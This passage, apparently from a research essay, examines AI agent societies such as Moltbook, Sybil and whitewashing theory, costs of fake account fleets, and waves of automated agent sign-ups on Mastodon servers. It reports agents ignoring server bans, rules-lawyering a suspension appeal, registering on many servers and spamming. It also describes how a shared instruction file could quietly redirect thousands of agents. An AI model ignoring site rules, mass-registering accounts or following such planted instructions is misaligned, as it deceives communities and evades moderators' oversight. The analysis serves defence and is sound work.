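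*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied how cooperation passes to newcomers. Agents played a game in which one gave up resources and another received twice the amount. The better-scoring half of each generation of 12 survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, and only the Claude groups benefited when agents could punish others. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes the effects of punishment in this work as mixed.

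Dante (2025) repeated Ostrom's experiment on talk and punishment with five agents. Ruan and Zhang report that the agents earned the maximum when they could make agreements and impose sanctions, but failed when they could only talk. Talk alone helped the people in the original experiment. If Dante's result holds for current models, agents' promises may need more enforcement than people's do, which is hard for an open network to provide.

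### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a version of Reddit for AI agents. Agents post, comment, vote and follow one another in topic-based communities called submolts, while people can only read. Anyone may register an agent, but the site has a single owner, so it is not an open network like Mastodon.

Participants typically run OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its user's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the user connects it to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions, which tells the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it. The agent reads the feed and may comment or write a post. The user can also describe the agent's character and interests. An agent's behavior therefore depends on its model, its user's instructions and Moltbook's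 own files, as *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) points out.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by October 6. The number of weekly active agents peaked briefly near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

Estimates of how many people were behind the agents differ sharply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost 107,000 X accounts linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all of them with only one agent, and conclude that there were no bot farms. But De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. One person can open many X accounts, and 71 percent of the linked accounts had neither a custom profile picture nor a description.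 Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or numbered names, among 13.7 percent of agents. The conclusion that there were no bot farms therefore seems doubtful.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was the agents' own. Goyal and colleagues cite an analysis of posting times which suggests that only a minority of active agents were autonomous.

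### Complaints without downvotes

Two of the largest studies reach almost opposite conclusions about norms on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,335 agents for the first month and reports that the agents developed local norms and actively enforced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days, found no evidence that agents enforced norms.

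Feng and colleagues looked for norms by grouping similar posts within each of 189 communities. A language model then judged whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm, and it found at least one norm in 130 communities. But a run of similar posts is at most a convention. Agents that use the same model and follow the same checklist may write similar posts without paying attention to each other. Some of the groups judged to show a norm consisted almost entirely of automated posts for minting mbc-20, a home-made digital token. Other agents complained that these posts were spam.

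The evidence of enforcement comes from complaints about token-minting spam. In communities unrelated to tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the minting, of which 305 complained about it. On February 9 alone, agents published 356,389 minting posts, 96 percent of that day's total. The complaints show that some agents' output condemned a breach by other agents. But complaining takes an agent very little effort, and the offender may never see the complaint. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the complaints reduced the spam.

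Zerhoudi and colleagues mainly measured votes and replies. Downvotes on posts equaled 0.6 percent of upvotes, and the 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of votes. A model trained to recognise arguments classified agents as disagreeing with what they were replying to in 0.01 percent of cases.

Feng and colleagues counted written disapproval, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for votes and arguments that might have discouraged the behaviour, so both can be right about what they counted. In Bicchieri's terms, a complaint can support a norm by showing others that someone disapproves, but only if they notice it. About two-thirds of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments. On NoSleep, by contrast, members' downvotes hid comments that broke the rules.

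Two smaller studies suggest that agents sometimes object in replies. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from the site's early days. Posts containing instructions drew a higher share of cautionary replies than other posts. But they identified cautionary replies by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", which could also appear in replies approving of the instructions. Zhang and colleagues looked at replies to posts that tried to manipulate or attack other agents. They classed 7.5 percent as defensive and 4.9 percent as compliant, while 17 percent treated the post as an interesting philosophical question.

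A few very active accounts can also make a community appear to share a view. In the five communities that Goyal and colleagues compared with similar ones on Reddit, the most active 1 percent of agents wrote 47.7 percent of the content, against 13.5 percent for the top 1 percent of Reddit users. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) found that two authors wrote 44 percent of the posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, for example about their rights. The 305 complaints about minting would be weaker evidence of a norm if they also came from a few accounts.

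### When Moltbook changed its instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to Moltbook's instruction files in archived copies, then compared the week before each change with the week after. They had only four days of data after the last change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
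| February 8 | Caps on new agents' first 24 hours | First-day actions per agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| February 25 | A maths puzzle before posts become visible, and looser advice on following | Posts flagged as spam: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About March 1 | New checklist, with a warning against posting just because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

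They conclude that hard constraints worked immediately, while agents ignored soft guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist. For example, the files had long advised agents to upvote good posts, but few did.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. The cryptocurrency ban was a sentence in an instruction file, not a technical limit. Cryptocurrency posts in the general community fell by 83 percent, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. Those figures imply that posts on other subjects fell by about 79 percent, so the ban probably did not cause most of the drop. The share later fell to 15.1 percent, possibly a delayed effect of the ban, then rose to 53.1 percent after the changes of February 25.

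The caps on new agents came a day before the surge in minting posts. Many agents that joined after February 8 may have existed only to mint tokens, in which case they would have commented little with or without a cap. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, although the limit was three.

Putting a custom on the checklist did not reliably make agents follow it either. The redesign included an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent afterward. The new checklist also made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of discussions in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 percent. Four days may have been too short for these habits to change. The halving of new posts is better evidence that an instruction worked, though activity on the site was already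 falling from its early peak.

Even where the changes worked, the agents were obeying the site's owner. They didn't have to infer a custom from each other, and they could have learned little from the votes if they had tried. A post's length, for instance, was almost unrelated to the number of upvotes it received. A Mastodon administrator has no such checklist to rewrite, because visiting agents take instructions from their own operators.

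### The fall in tone

Zhang and colleagues describe an influx of agents on Moltbook that resembles the Eternal September on Usenet. The site grew from 149 agents on January 30 to more than 27,000 by February 5. During this growth, their measure of average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. They suggest that the newcomers diluted the existing community's tone and norms.

The comparison has some merit, since both networks received far more newcomers than their existing members could have taught. But Usenet's regulars had been teaching their customs to new students every autumn for years, while Moltbook was only a few days old and its 149 agents had hardly had time to form any. Sentiment may have fallen simply because the newcomers wrote different kinds of posts. An introduction tends to sound more cheerful than a technical question or a minting command, but neither of those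 need break a norm. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they scored sentiment, or show whether the fall came from the newcomers or the earlier agents.

A better test would track the early agents separately, pick a custom they followed, and check whether newcomers adopted it and whether anyone corrected those who didn't. Moltbook's agents may not have stayed long enough for this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent before the end of the 40 days. Usenet lost its customs even with veterans to defend them, and Moltbook may never have had many veterans.

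### Obeying rules elsewhere

A website's robots.txt file lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, should leave alone. The file can't stop a crawler that ignores it, so it offers a field test of whether bots obey voluntarily. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, changed the file on a university's websites and observed 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and crawlers for AI search services rarely checked the file.

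Most crawlers, however, are not agents. They follow a fixed program and don't use a language model to decide what to do next, so when they ignore a site's rules, the reason is usually a decision by the company that runs them. The study is therefore better evidence about operators than about models. It is still a warning for open networks, because an agent can't follow a site's rules if its operator doesn't fetch them.

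Operators also choose which model an agent runs on, and can change it without changing the account's name. Models differed widely in the game that Piedrahita and colleagues ran, so an agent that has behaved well for months may suddenly become much less reliable when its operator switches models.

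## What free identities do to cooperation

An agent keeps its account and its record when its operator switches models. But an operator can also abandon an account with a bad record and open another, or run a hundred accounts as if they belonged to a hundred people. Both tricks are older than AI agents, and the main theoretical results about them date from the early 2000s.

### One party posing as many

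In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent participants to gain influence. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about peer-to-peer systems, some of which protect a file by keeping copies on several strangers' computers. The extra copies don't protect the file if one attacker owns all the computers. A poll on a social network fails in the same way if one operator owns most of the accounts that vote.

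In Douceur's model, parties know each other only through the messages they exchange. Someone who wants to know whether two accounts belong to different parties can ask a trusted authority, test the accounts directly, or rely on other accounts to vouch for them.

A direct test has to set a task that one party could not do for two accounts at once, such as solving a hard computational puzzle for each within a time limit. The weakest honest member must also be able to pass, so a party with 500 times that member's computing power can pass as 500 members. Members must test every account at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve the puzzle for one account, then use the same computer for the next, and repeat this for any number of accounts.

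Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a network accepts any newcomer whom ten members vouch for. An attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one old computer can pass the test under one name with ten members, then under another name with the next ten. In a network of 1,000 members, the attacker can get 100 accounts accepted this way.

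Without an authority, a network can rule out one party posing as many only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all accounts at the same time, and more accounts must vouch for a newcomer than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

Even so, an open network will not necessarily be overrun, and an authority does not by itself solve the problem. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way for the authority to ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, doing so takes manual or in-person checks. Public blockchains respond to the problem by tying influence to computing power or money, but that is little help to a social network whose members want each person to have one voice.

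Free identities also weaken limits on individual accounts. NoSleep limited each author to one story a day, but someone with 50 accounts could have submitted 50. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, treats rate limits as effective only if identities are not free.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists instilling norms as a possible aim of a Sybil attack. An operator could also use a hundred accounts to make an existing custom look abandoned.

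### Returning under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) gives the example of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse, then another where she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

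They model how much cooperation survives when new names are free. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Players can look up what each name has done before, but they can't tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

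When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and defecting for one round against anyone who has just cheated. A player who cheats gains 1 point, then loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the player is likely to leave. When players can change names at will, a cheater can come back as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with them again.

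Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating with everybody after a single defection. This would deter whitewashing, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole group.

A sturdier solution is for newcomers to pay dues. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer must cooperate and the veteran may defect. Veterans cooperate with each other, and newcomers do the same. To limit the waste, a public random draw decides in each round whether veterans collect dues. In a large group where mistakes are rare, they need to collect with probability

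q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

Suppose there are 1,000 players and a tenth of them are replaced each round, so 100 are newcomers and q is about 0.585. In a round with dues, about 90 newcomers meet veterans. In each of these pairs, the newcomer loses 1 point and the veteran earns 2, so the 90 pairs earn 90 points instead of 180. Everyone else cooperates, so the whole group earns 910 points instead of 1,000. Since veterans collect dues in 58.5 percent of rounds, the group averages about 947 points per round.

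A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 extra point. The cheater has a 90 percent chance of still playing in the next round, and that round has a 58.5 percent chance of having dues. In a round with dues, a player with a new name scores 2 points less than a veteran would against a veteran and 1 point less against a newcomer, which averages to 1.9 points less. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9, or about 1 point, which cancels the gain.

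The group loses a share α/(2 − α) of what it could have earned, which is about 5 percent in this example. The loss would be 1 percent if a fiftieth of the players left each round and 14 percent if a quarter did. Rapid turnover among agents would therefore make the dues more burdensome. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) does substantially better when the group is large, players make occasional mistakes, and α is below 0.3. A new name has to be worth less than an old one, and transferring points from newcomers to veterans is the least wasteful way to achieve this.

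Some real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage until they build a reputation. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation had to send their card first. New mail servers are also at a disadvantage because their legitimate messages can end up in spam folders, but nobody gains from that.

The 5 percent is probably too low for most real communities. Players in the model leave at random, but newcomers to Wikipedia were more likely to leave after an editor undid their work. Losing newcomers who would have become veterans harms a community more than losing a few points.

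The model also limits each player to one name at a time, whereas an operator can prepare a stock of accounts and switch to a fresh one whenever one gets into trouble. If dues are a real loss, the operator bears that loss for every account. But if a server only requires accounts to be a month old, the operator can create a thousand at once and wait a month, with almost no effort or expense.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that sell services. A new identity may cost almost nothing, but winning back customers can still be expensive, because a good rating attracts more business when a long record supports it. Whitewashing is therefore much less attractive to an agent that earns money from its record than to one that only posts spam.

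### Free names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to avoid the dues without revealing who anyone is. An intermediary gives each person only one free, permanent pseudonym for a particular community. Players can still use ordinary names, but others will defect against anyone who does. All honest players therefore choose the permanent pseudonym, and full cooperation becomes possible again, apart from mistakes.

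The intermediary can certify a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography by analogy to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A player writes a new name on a letter, seals it inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The player takes out the letter and has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

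This is consistent with Douceur's result, because the intermediary is a central authority. The intermediary still has to recognise each applicant, and someone who borrows a friend's identity can get a second pseudonym. The community must also decide how widely each pseudonym applies. A single pseudonym for the whole internet would make a bad record hard to escape, but it would link a person's posts in an Alcoholics Anonymous group to everything else they do online. Personhood credentials are a recent version of the same idea.

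### Accounts that share a cost

Many networks instead make each account cost money, for example by requiring a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows why someone operating several accounts may pay much less than this seems to require. Identity amortization occurs when several accounts share a resource and so cost less in total than if each had its own.

Suppose a resource costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account also has its own cost c. Then g accounts cost

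g(K + c) with separate resources

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc with shared ones

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

In the paper's main example, someone who needs one Google account buys a verification code for 14 cents. An attacker can instead buy a SIM card and use it for five accounts. Each account also needs an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents. Sixty accounts cost $8.74 with separate codes, $5.38 with shared SIM cards at 42 cents each, and $2.02 with shared cards at 14 cents each. A defender who assumes separate verifications would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The error is larger when the attacker already has a card with room for one more account, because that account costs 0.57 cents rather than 14.57.

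These prices date from 2013 and 2014. When Maleki and colleagues used recent prices for the codes and kept the other figures, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. They did not measure actual attacks.

Raising the price of codes can burden honest users without affecting attackers. If codes cost a cent more, an honest user pays the extra cent, while an attacker with 42-cent SIM cards pays nothing more. Limiting each number to three accounts would remove the attacker's saving at that SIM price without raising the cost of opening just one account, though it would inconvenience a family that shares a phone.

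Networks sometimes loosen such limits for good reasons. Tor, a volunteer-run network for anonymous browsing, limits how many of its servers, called relays, can share an internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight because addresses were scarce. An attacker who wanted to control a quarter of the relays in one directory role would have needed 938 relays, which required 469 addresses before the change and 118 after. In the model, the higher limit made the attack 8 to 72 percent cheaper, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a relay.

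On Mastodon, an operator who buys one domain name and sets up a server can create any number of accounts on it, so the domain's cost per account soon becomes negligible. But sharing a server can also expose an attacker, because other administrators can see that the accounts are on the same server and defederate it, whereas a thousand Nostr keys can have nothing visible in common.

### Who is deceived, and what can be counted

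One party can hold many accounts without being an attacker, and accounts that behave alike can belong to different parties. It helps to ask whether anyone is being deceived and whether votes or reviews still mean what they appear to mean.

| Case | Is anyone deceived? | Can votes or reviews be counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Yes, about how many parties are taking part | Not by account |
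| Whitewashing | Yes, about the account's past | Current votes can, but old reviews no longer follow the operator |
| Fleet declared by its operator | No, if the declaration is visible | Yes, if the whole fleet counts once |
| Same model, different owners | No | Votes can, but reviews are weaker evidence than their number suggests |

A person with one account for work and another for a support group hides the connection between them but gains no extra influence. But if both accounts vote in the same poll, the person has two votes while everyone else has one.

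A fleet of agents can mislead people even when its operator has declared it. Suppose a company labels 50 agents as its own and all of them upvote its product. Anyone who opens their profiles can see who owns them, but most readers see only the total. To prevent this, the software would have to group votes by operator, which would give operators who want influence a reason not to declare their agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty in organisations that make decisions by voting on a blockchain. Capping the voting power of AI agents would require a way to tell them from people and stop them multiplying their identities, and no current standard guarantees this.

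Separate ownership can also be misleading. If the supplier of a popular agent program, or of a shared checklist like Moltbook's, added an instruction to praise its products, thousands of agents might comply without their owners noticing. One company would then be behind all the reviews, even though the accounts belonged to different people. This is close to a Sybil attack, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists taking over other parties' agents as a way to mount one.

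Agents can also act alike without any common instructions, simply because they run the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B a series of questions, each with one true and one false answer. The agents tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical, was about 0.70. For N agents with an average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is

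N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents therefore counted as about 1.4 independent ones, and by this formula a thousand would also count as about 1.4. The correlation between agents running different models was 0.40, so ten of those counted as 2.2.

These were small models, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have increased the overlap. But the problem seems broader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also made related errors, especially larger models and those from the same company. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which compared models' answers on 12 topics, even pairs of different models agreed more often than people, who agreed 14 percent of the time.

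*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement is too much depends on how much one would expect from independent answers. Two models that each get 80 percent of questions right would agree on 68 percent by chance if all questions were equally hard. If some questions are easy for everyone, independent models would agree more often. Ten people who read the same newspaper also count as fewer than ten independent sources.

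Whether to count agents that run the same model separately depends on what the count is for. If members vote on a server's rules and each agent faithfully reports what its owner wants, ten owners should have ten votes, even if all their agents run the same model. But when ten such agents review a piece of software, readers may get little more than one independent opinion.

### What agents make cheaper

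Opening many accounts was cheap long before agents could run them. In the older prices that Maleki and colleagues used, the cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents each. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for verifying an account by text message in the year to July 2025: 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 26 cents in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Some purchases fail, however. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large supplier and more than 90 percent with another.

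But a newly verified account has no history and little credibility. Somebody has to use it for months, reply to other people and keep its opinions and life story consistent. If this takes five minutes a day, a thousand accounts need 83 hours of work every day, or about ten people working full time. Agents can do this work, and running more accounts need not take the operator much more time. A requirement that newcomers behave well for months then becomes much easier to meet with a thousand accounts.

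There is less direct evidence for this than for account prices. The University of Cambridge researchers say that generative AI has made bots more persuasive and harder to spot, and they mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Operators have therefore tried the method, but investigators found this network. The verification prices also exclude the cost of the language model, which depends on how much each account reads and writes.

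Blockchain registries give some idea of how many agent identities exist. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 by October 2026, and that agents made more than 160 million payments through x402, a payment protocol for software, in the year before June.

Many of these identities may have no working agent behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents, on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It found more than 170,000 registrations, but only 3 to 15 percent on each blockchain had a valid description and at least one live service. Raising an agent's reputation above the study's threshold for trust cost a median of 0.27 to 5.5 cents.

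On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of the registered agents, and almost half the registrations came in batches. Some of this was due to platforms that register agents for others. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1 percent of wallets held only 12.1 percent. That might mean more people were involved, but one person can own any number of wallets.

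## Admission by approval, price or vouching

However easy accounts become to create, each one must still get past somebody's sign-up form. In August and September 2026, large numbers of automated applicants tried to register on Mastodon servers. Some administrators relied on reviewing every application, others rewrote their rules, and two announced that they would bill AI agents.

### The sign-up wave of 2026

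In May 2023, spammers promoting cryptocurrency scams pushed sign-ups on the Mastodon server mastodon.social from about three a minute to 900, according to Krebs on Security (2023). A later attack targeted small and abandoned servers, and TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks* reports that Rochko urged administrators to start approving registrations by hand.

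By 2025, applications had become harder to judge. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, who runs a small Mastodon server, on a campaign he suspected of using a language model to study the server, write a plausible application and then post links to market research reports. The newsletter Fediverse Report titled its June 25, 2026 issue "LLMs Join The Fediverse" (Connected Places, *Newsletter signup*). Its account, fediversereport, wrote that AI bots were overwhelming the application process.

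On August 30, Szell (2026) reported that attempted sign-ups on the server datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000 percent in a few weeks. Szell blamed AI bots but gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 2 a day to 25 or from 200 to 2,500. The server added a rule, "Only human users", but Szell said it would not deter the bots.

The best-documented part of the wave is a series of bulk registrations connected with the name "BoomProtocolProbe". IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, began collecting administrators' advice about it on September 11. In IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), one administrator describes rejecting dozens of applications by hand before setting up an automatic block, which stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. That rate is far below the rate of 2023, but a volunteer would still have to reject about 177 applications a day by hand. The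 methods used in the attack changed several times within days, and each defence soon stopped working. IFTAS asked administrators to exchange details privately in case whoever was responsible was reading their posts.

*購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (Spiegel, 2026) quotes a notice in which Mastodon's developers acknowledged the wave and warned that a remedy would probably need deep changes to the sign-up process. On November 26, when version 5.0 was still a release candidate, Mastodon (2026) told app developers that it would deprecate an interface through which programs could register new users directly. Mastodon's developers knew of few apps that had ever used it, but attackers had. Apps will instead send new users through the authorisation step that most of them already use for logging in. Deprecating the interface discourages its use without removing it, and servers that put off upgrading will keep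 the old version.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

During the same weeks, journalists and academics received a flood of emails from AI agents looking for paid work. The agents came from iLands, a platform where people create agents and the company supplies what the agents need to act online. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) explains that an agent's earnings can pay for the computing it needs to keep running. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) compares the business to Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, and reports that agents typically offered research for about $25.

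Kaixin Tang, the founder, described the platform's economics in a post on X. Its currency is the token (not the unit of text that language models process), and about 1,000 tokens represent a dollar of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends about 230 a day on average. When its balance reaches zero, it enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents in September, 173 of them in Deep Rest. The iLands home page listed 77,508 active agents on October 23.

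By Tang's figures, 27,000 agents use about $6,200 worth of computing a day, so a single $25 job would pay for about 109 days of an average agent's computing. Tang also wrote that iLands was covering much of this cost itself, so the agents' need to earn was less pressing than their emails suggested.

No public evidence links iLands to the Boom Protocol accounts. The idea of a connection seems to come from timing and from posts such as one by the moderator of the server wandering.shop (proprietor, 2026). The moderator said that a report of sign-up spam on other servers had led to the Tedium article, but that article is about emails and mentions no Mastodon registrations. IFTAS's page on Boom Protocol doesn't mention iLands. iLands' count of agents that have acted on outside social networks covers only X, where there were 5,210 by October 23, so it doesn't show whether any were active on Mastodon.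 The styles also differ, since iLands agents introduce themselves with individual names and life stories, while the Boom Protocol accounts were alike enough for administrators to filter in bulk.

Some iLands agents may have applied to Mastodon servers anyway. It is also unclear how much language models were involved in the Boom Protocol registrations. IFTAS lists them under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation" without giving its reasons, and a person repeatedly adjusting an ordinary script could also have produced the changes in tactics.

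### Approval by a moderator

When a Mastodon server requires approval, applicants write a few lines about why they want to join and can't post until a moderator accepts them. The moderator of wandering.shop credited this with sparing the server from the September wave. Programs can still apply, though, and Spiegel describes servers where automated applications piled up until they buried the real ones.

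Suppose 10 people and 100 programs apply to a server in a week, and reading each application takes two minutes. The moderator needs 3 hours and 40 minutes to read them all, compared with 20 minutes if only the people had applied. If the moderator recognises 90 of the programs and wrongly turns away one person, the server gains nine people and ten programs. The moderator would have to recognise 99 of the 100 programs to reduce them to a tenth of new members.

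Longer applications make this worse, because an essay might take a person half an hour, while a language model can write one in seconds after reading the server's rules and recent posts. Tools can help with the queue. *Fediponics* (Downes, 2026) describes one that scores each sign-up and passes alerts between servers, but Downes had not tried it. A score that catches crude scripts may still miss a well-written application.

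Wrong refusals are also hard to notice, because the people a moderator turns away rarely come back to complain. This worried Kingsbury. On a server for a niche community, one wrong decision can cut a person off from that community, and he said he had neither the time nor the emotional energy to keep making such decisions under regular attack.

Some servers instead review accounts after they open. This spares honest newcomers the wait, but an agent can post until somebody looks. The Welsh server toot.wales uses both prior approval and later review, according to a draft risk assessment by Toot Wales. *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account*, an undated post signed by an AI agent named Andy, reports that the agent registered on a dozen servers. It says mastodon.social suspended the agent, three servers stopped it with a test meant for people, and toot.wales let it post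 with "no questions asked".

### Invitations and vouching

An administrator can also close public sign-up and admit only people who hold an invitation from a member. Spiegel sometimes sees such servers. Bluesky required invitation codes until February 2024, and people sold them on eBay.

With invitations, members judge newcomers instead of moderators, and they often know the person already. Invitations also limit growth, but not by much if new members can invite others immediately. If every member gets five invitations, one agent can bring in five more, which bring in 25, and after four rounds it has added 780 accounts. A three-month wait before anyone may invite would spread those four rounds over about a year. Lobsters, an invitation-only site for links about computing, publishes the whole tree of who invited whom. If a group of bad accounts traces back to one member, moderators can deal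 with the whole branch at once, at some risk to innocent people on it.

Vouching is stricter because a member takes some responsibility for a particular newcomer, who may have arrived as a stranger. Open-source software projects began to adopt it in 2026, after AI tools flooded them with proposed changes that looked plausible but were often useless. In February, the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released a system called Vouch and used it for Ghostty, his terminal program. A project keeps a public list of accounts that its maintainers have vouched for or denounced, and software can automatically close a proposed change from anyone who isn't vouched for. Projects can also use each other's lists, so a contributor who has earned trust in one doesn't have to earn it again in another.

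In arguing for Vouch, Hashimoto describes a change like the one that has happened to sign-up forms. Understanding a program well enough to change it used to take so much effort that few unqualified people tried, which protected maintainers even though nobody had planned it. Once a model can write the change, maintainers can infer little about the person who submitted it. Vouch relies on relationships instead. This can discourage first-time contributors who know nobody, because they must get a maintainer's attention before their work is considered.

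Douceur's result that a few accepted accounts can vouch for any number of others applies when vouching is careless. In Vouch, the maintainers decide who may vouch. Larger networks can use the pattern of links among all members, as Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed with SybilGuard in 2006. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but must deceive an honest member to get a link to that member. The fake accounts therefore have relatively few links to the rest of the network. SybilGuard uses this to limit how many fake accounts an honest member will accept for each of those links, however many the attacker creates.

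Agents threaten the assumption that vouches are hard to get. An agent that chats pleasantly with 500 people for three months may well persuade 20 of them to vouch for it. A network could respond by making vouching risky, for instance by suspending a member's right to vouch after two bad recommendations. But members would then be reluctant to vouch for anyone except old friends, which would make it even harder for newcomers without friends on the network to join.

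### A bill for agents

In September 2026, the server toot.wales introduced fees for AI agents. Earlier that month, its administrator, jaz (2026), had complained of "being rules-lawyered" by an AI agent that was appealing its suspension. The agent had argued that the server's policy prohibited things such as mirroring content and unmonitored cross-posting, and that it had done none of them. On September 16, jaz announced a policy that was harder to dispute. An AI agent must pay $100 to have its account processed and $10 for each email to the team, and must name a human owner who vouches for it.

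The same post by jaz (2026) includes an email from an agent calling itself Arkady. It had signed up that afternoon before reading the policy. It could not meet the terms and would not post anything, so it asked for its account to be deleted. Jaz planned to reply that agents should read the policy before creating an account, and that Arkady still owed $110.

The terms were a small success, since they led one agent to leave without anyone having to suspend it. But they did not stop it from registering, and a moderator still had to read the email and delete the account. The sign-up process did not collect the $110, so jaz would have to find the owner, whom the agent had declined, or was unable, to name.

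Arkady is also very weak evidence of how other agents behave, because an agent that never reads the terms doesn't write to apologise for breaking them. If 100 agents register and only one reads the policy, the administrator hears from that one and still has 99 other agent accounts. A second administrator, stux (2026), had already found that agents ignored a plain ban, and on the same day replaced the ban on mstdn.social with a charge of €100 plus €10 per email, doubled for agents that ignored it. An agent that ignores a ban has no obvious reason to notice a price on the same page. Neither administrator had reported a payment at the time.

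An entry fee can keep out an agent that doesn't read the rules only if the software requires payment before opening an account, so that the agent is blocked even if it doesn't understand why. A server that can't tell which applicants are agents must charge people as well.

### What a fee would have to be

Tang's figures make it possible to estimate what price would be too high for an iLands agent. The next table compares the agent with two hypothetical people, one earning $5 a day and the other $15 an hour.

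| Fee | Agent's running costs | Share of an agent's starting balance | Person on $5 a day | Person on $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.3 days | 10% to 33% | 0.2 days' pay | 4 minutes' pay |
| $3 | 13 days | 30% to 100% | 0.6 days' pay | 12 minutes' pay |
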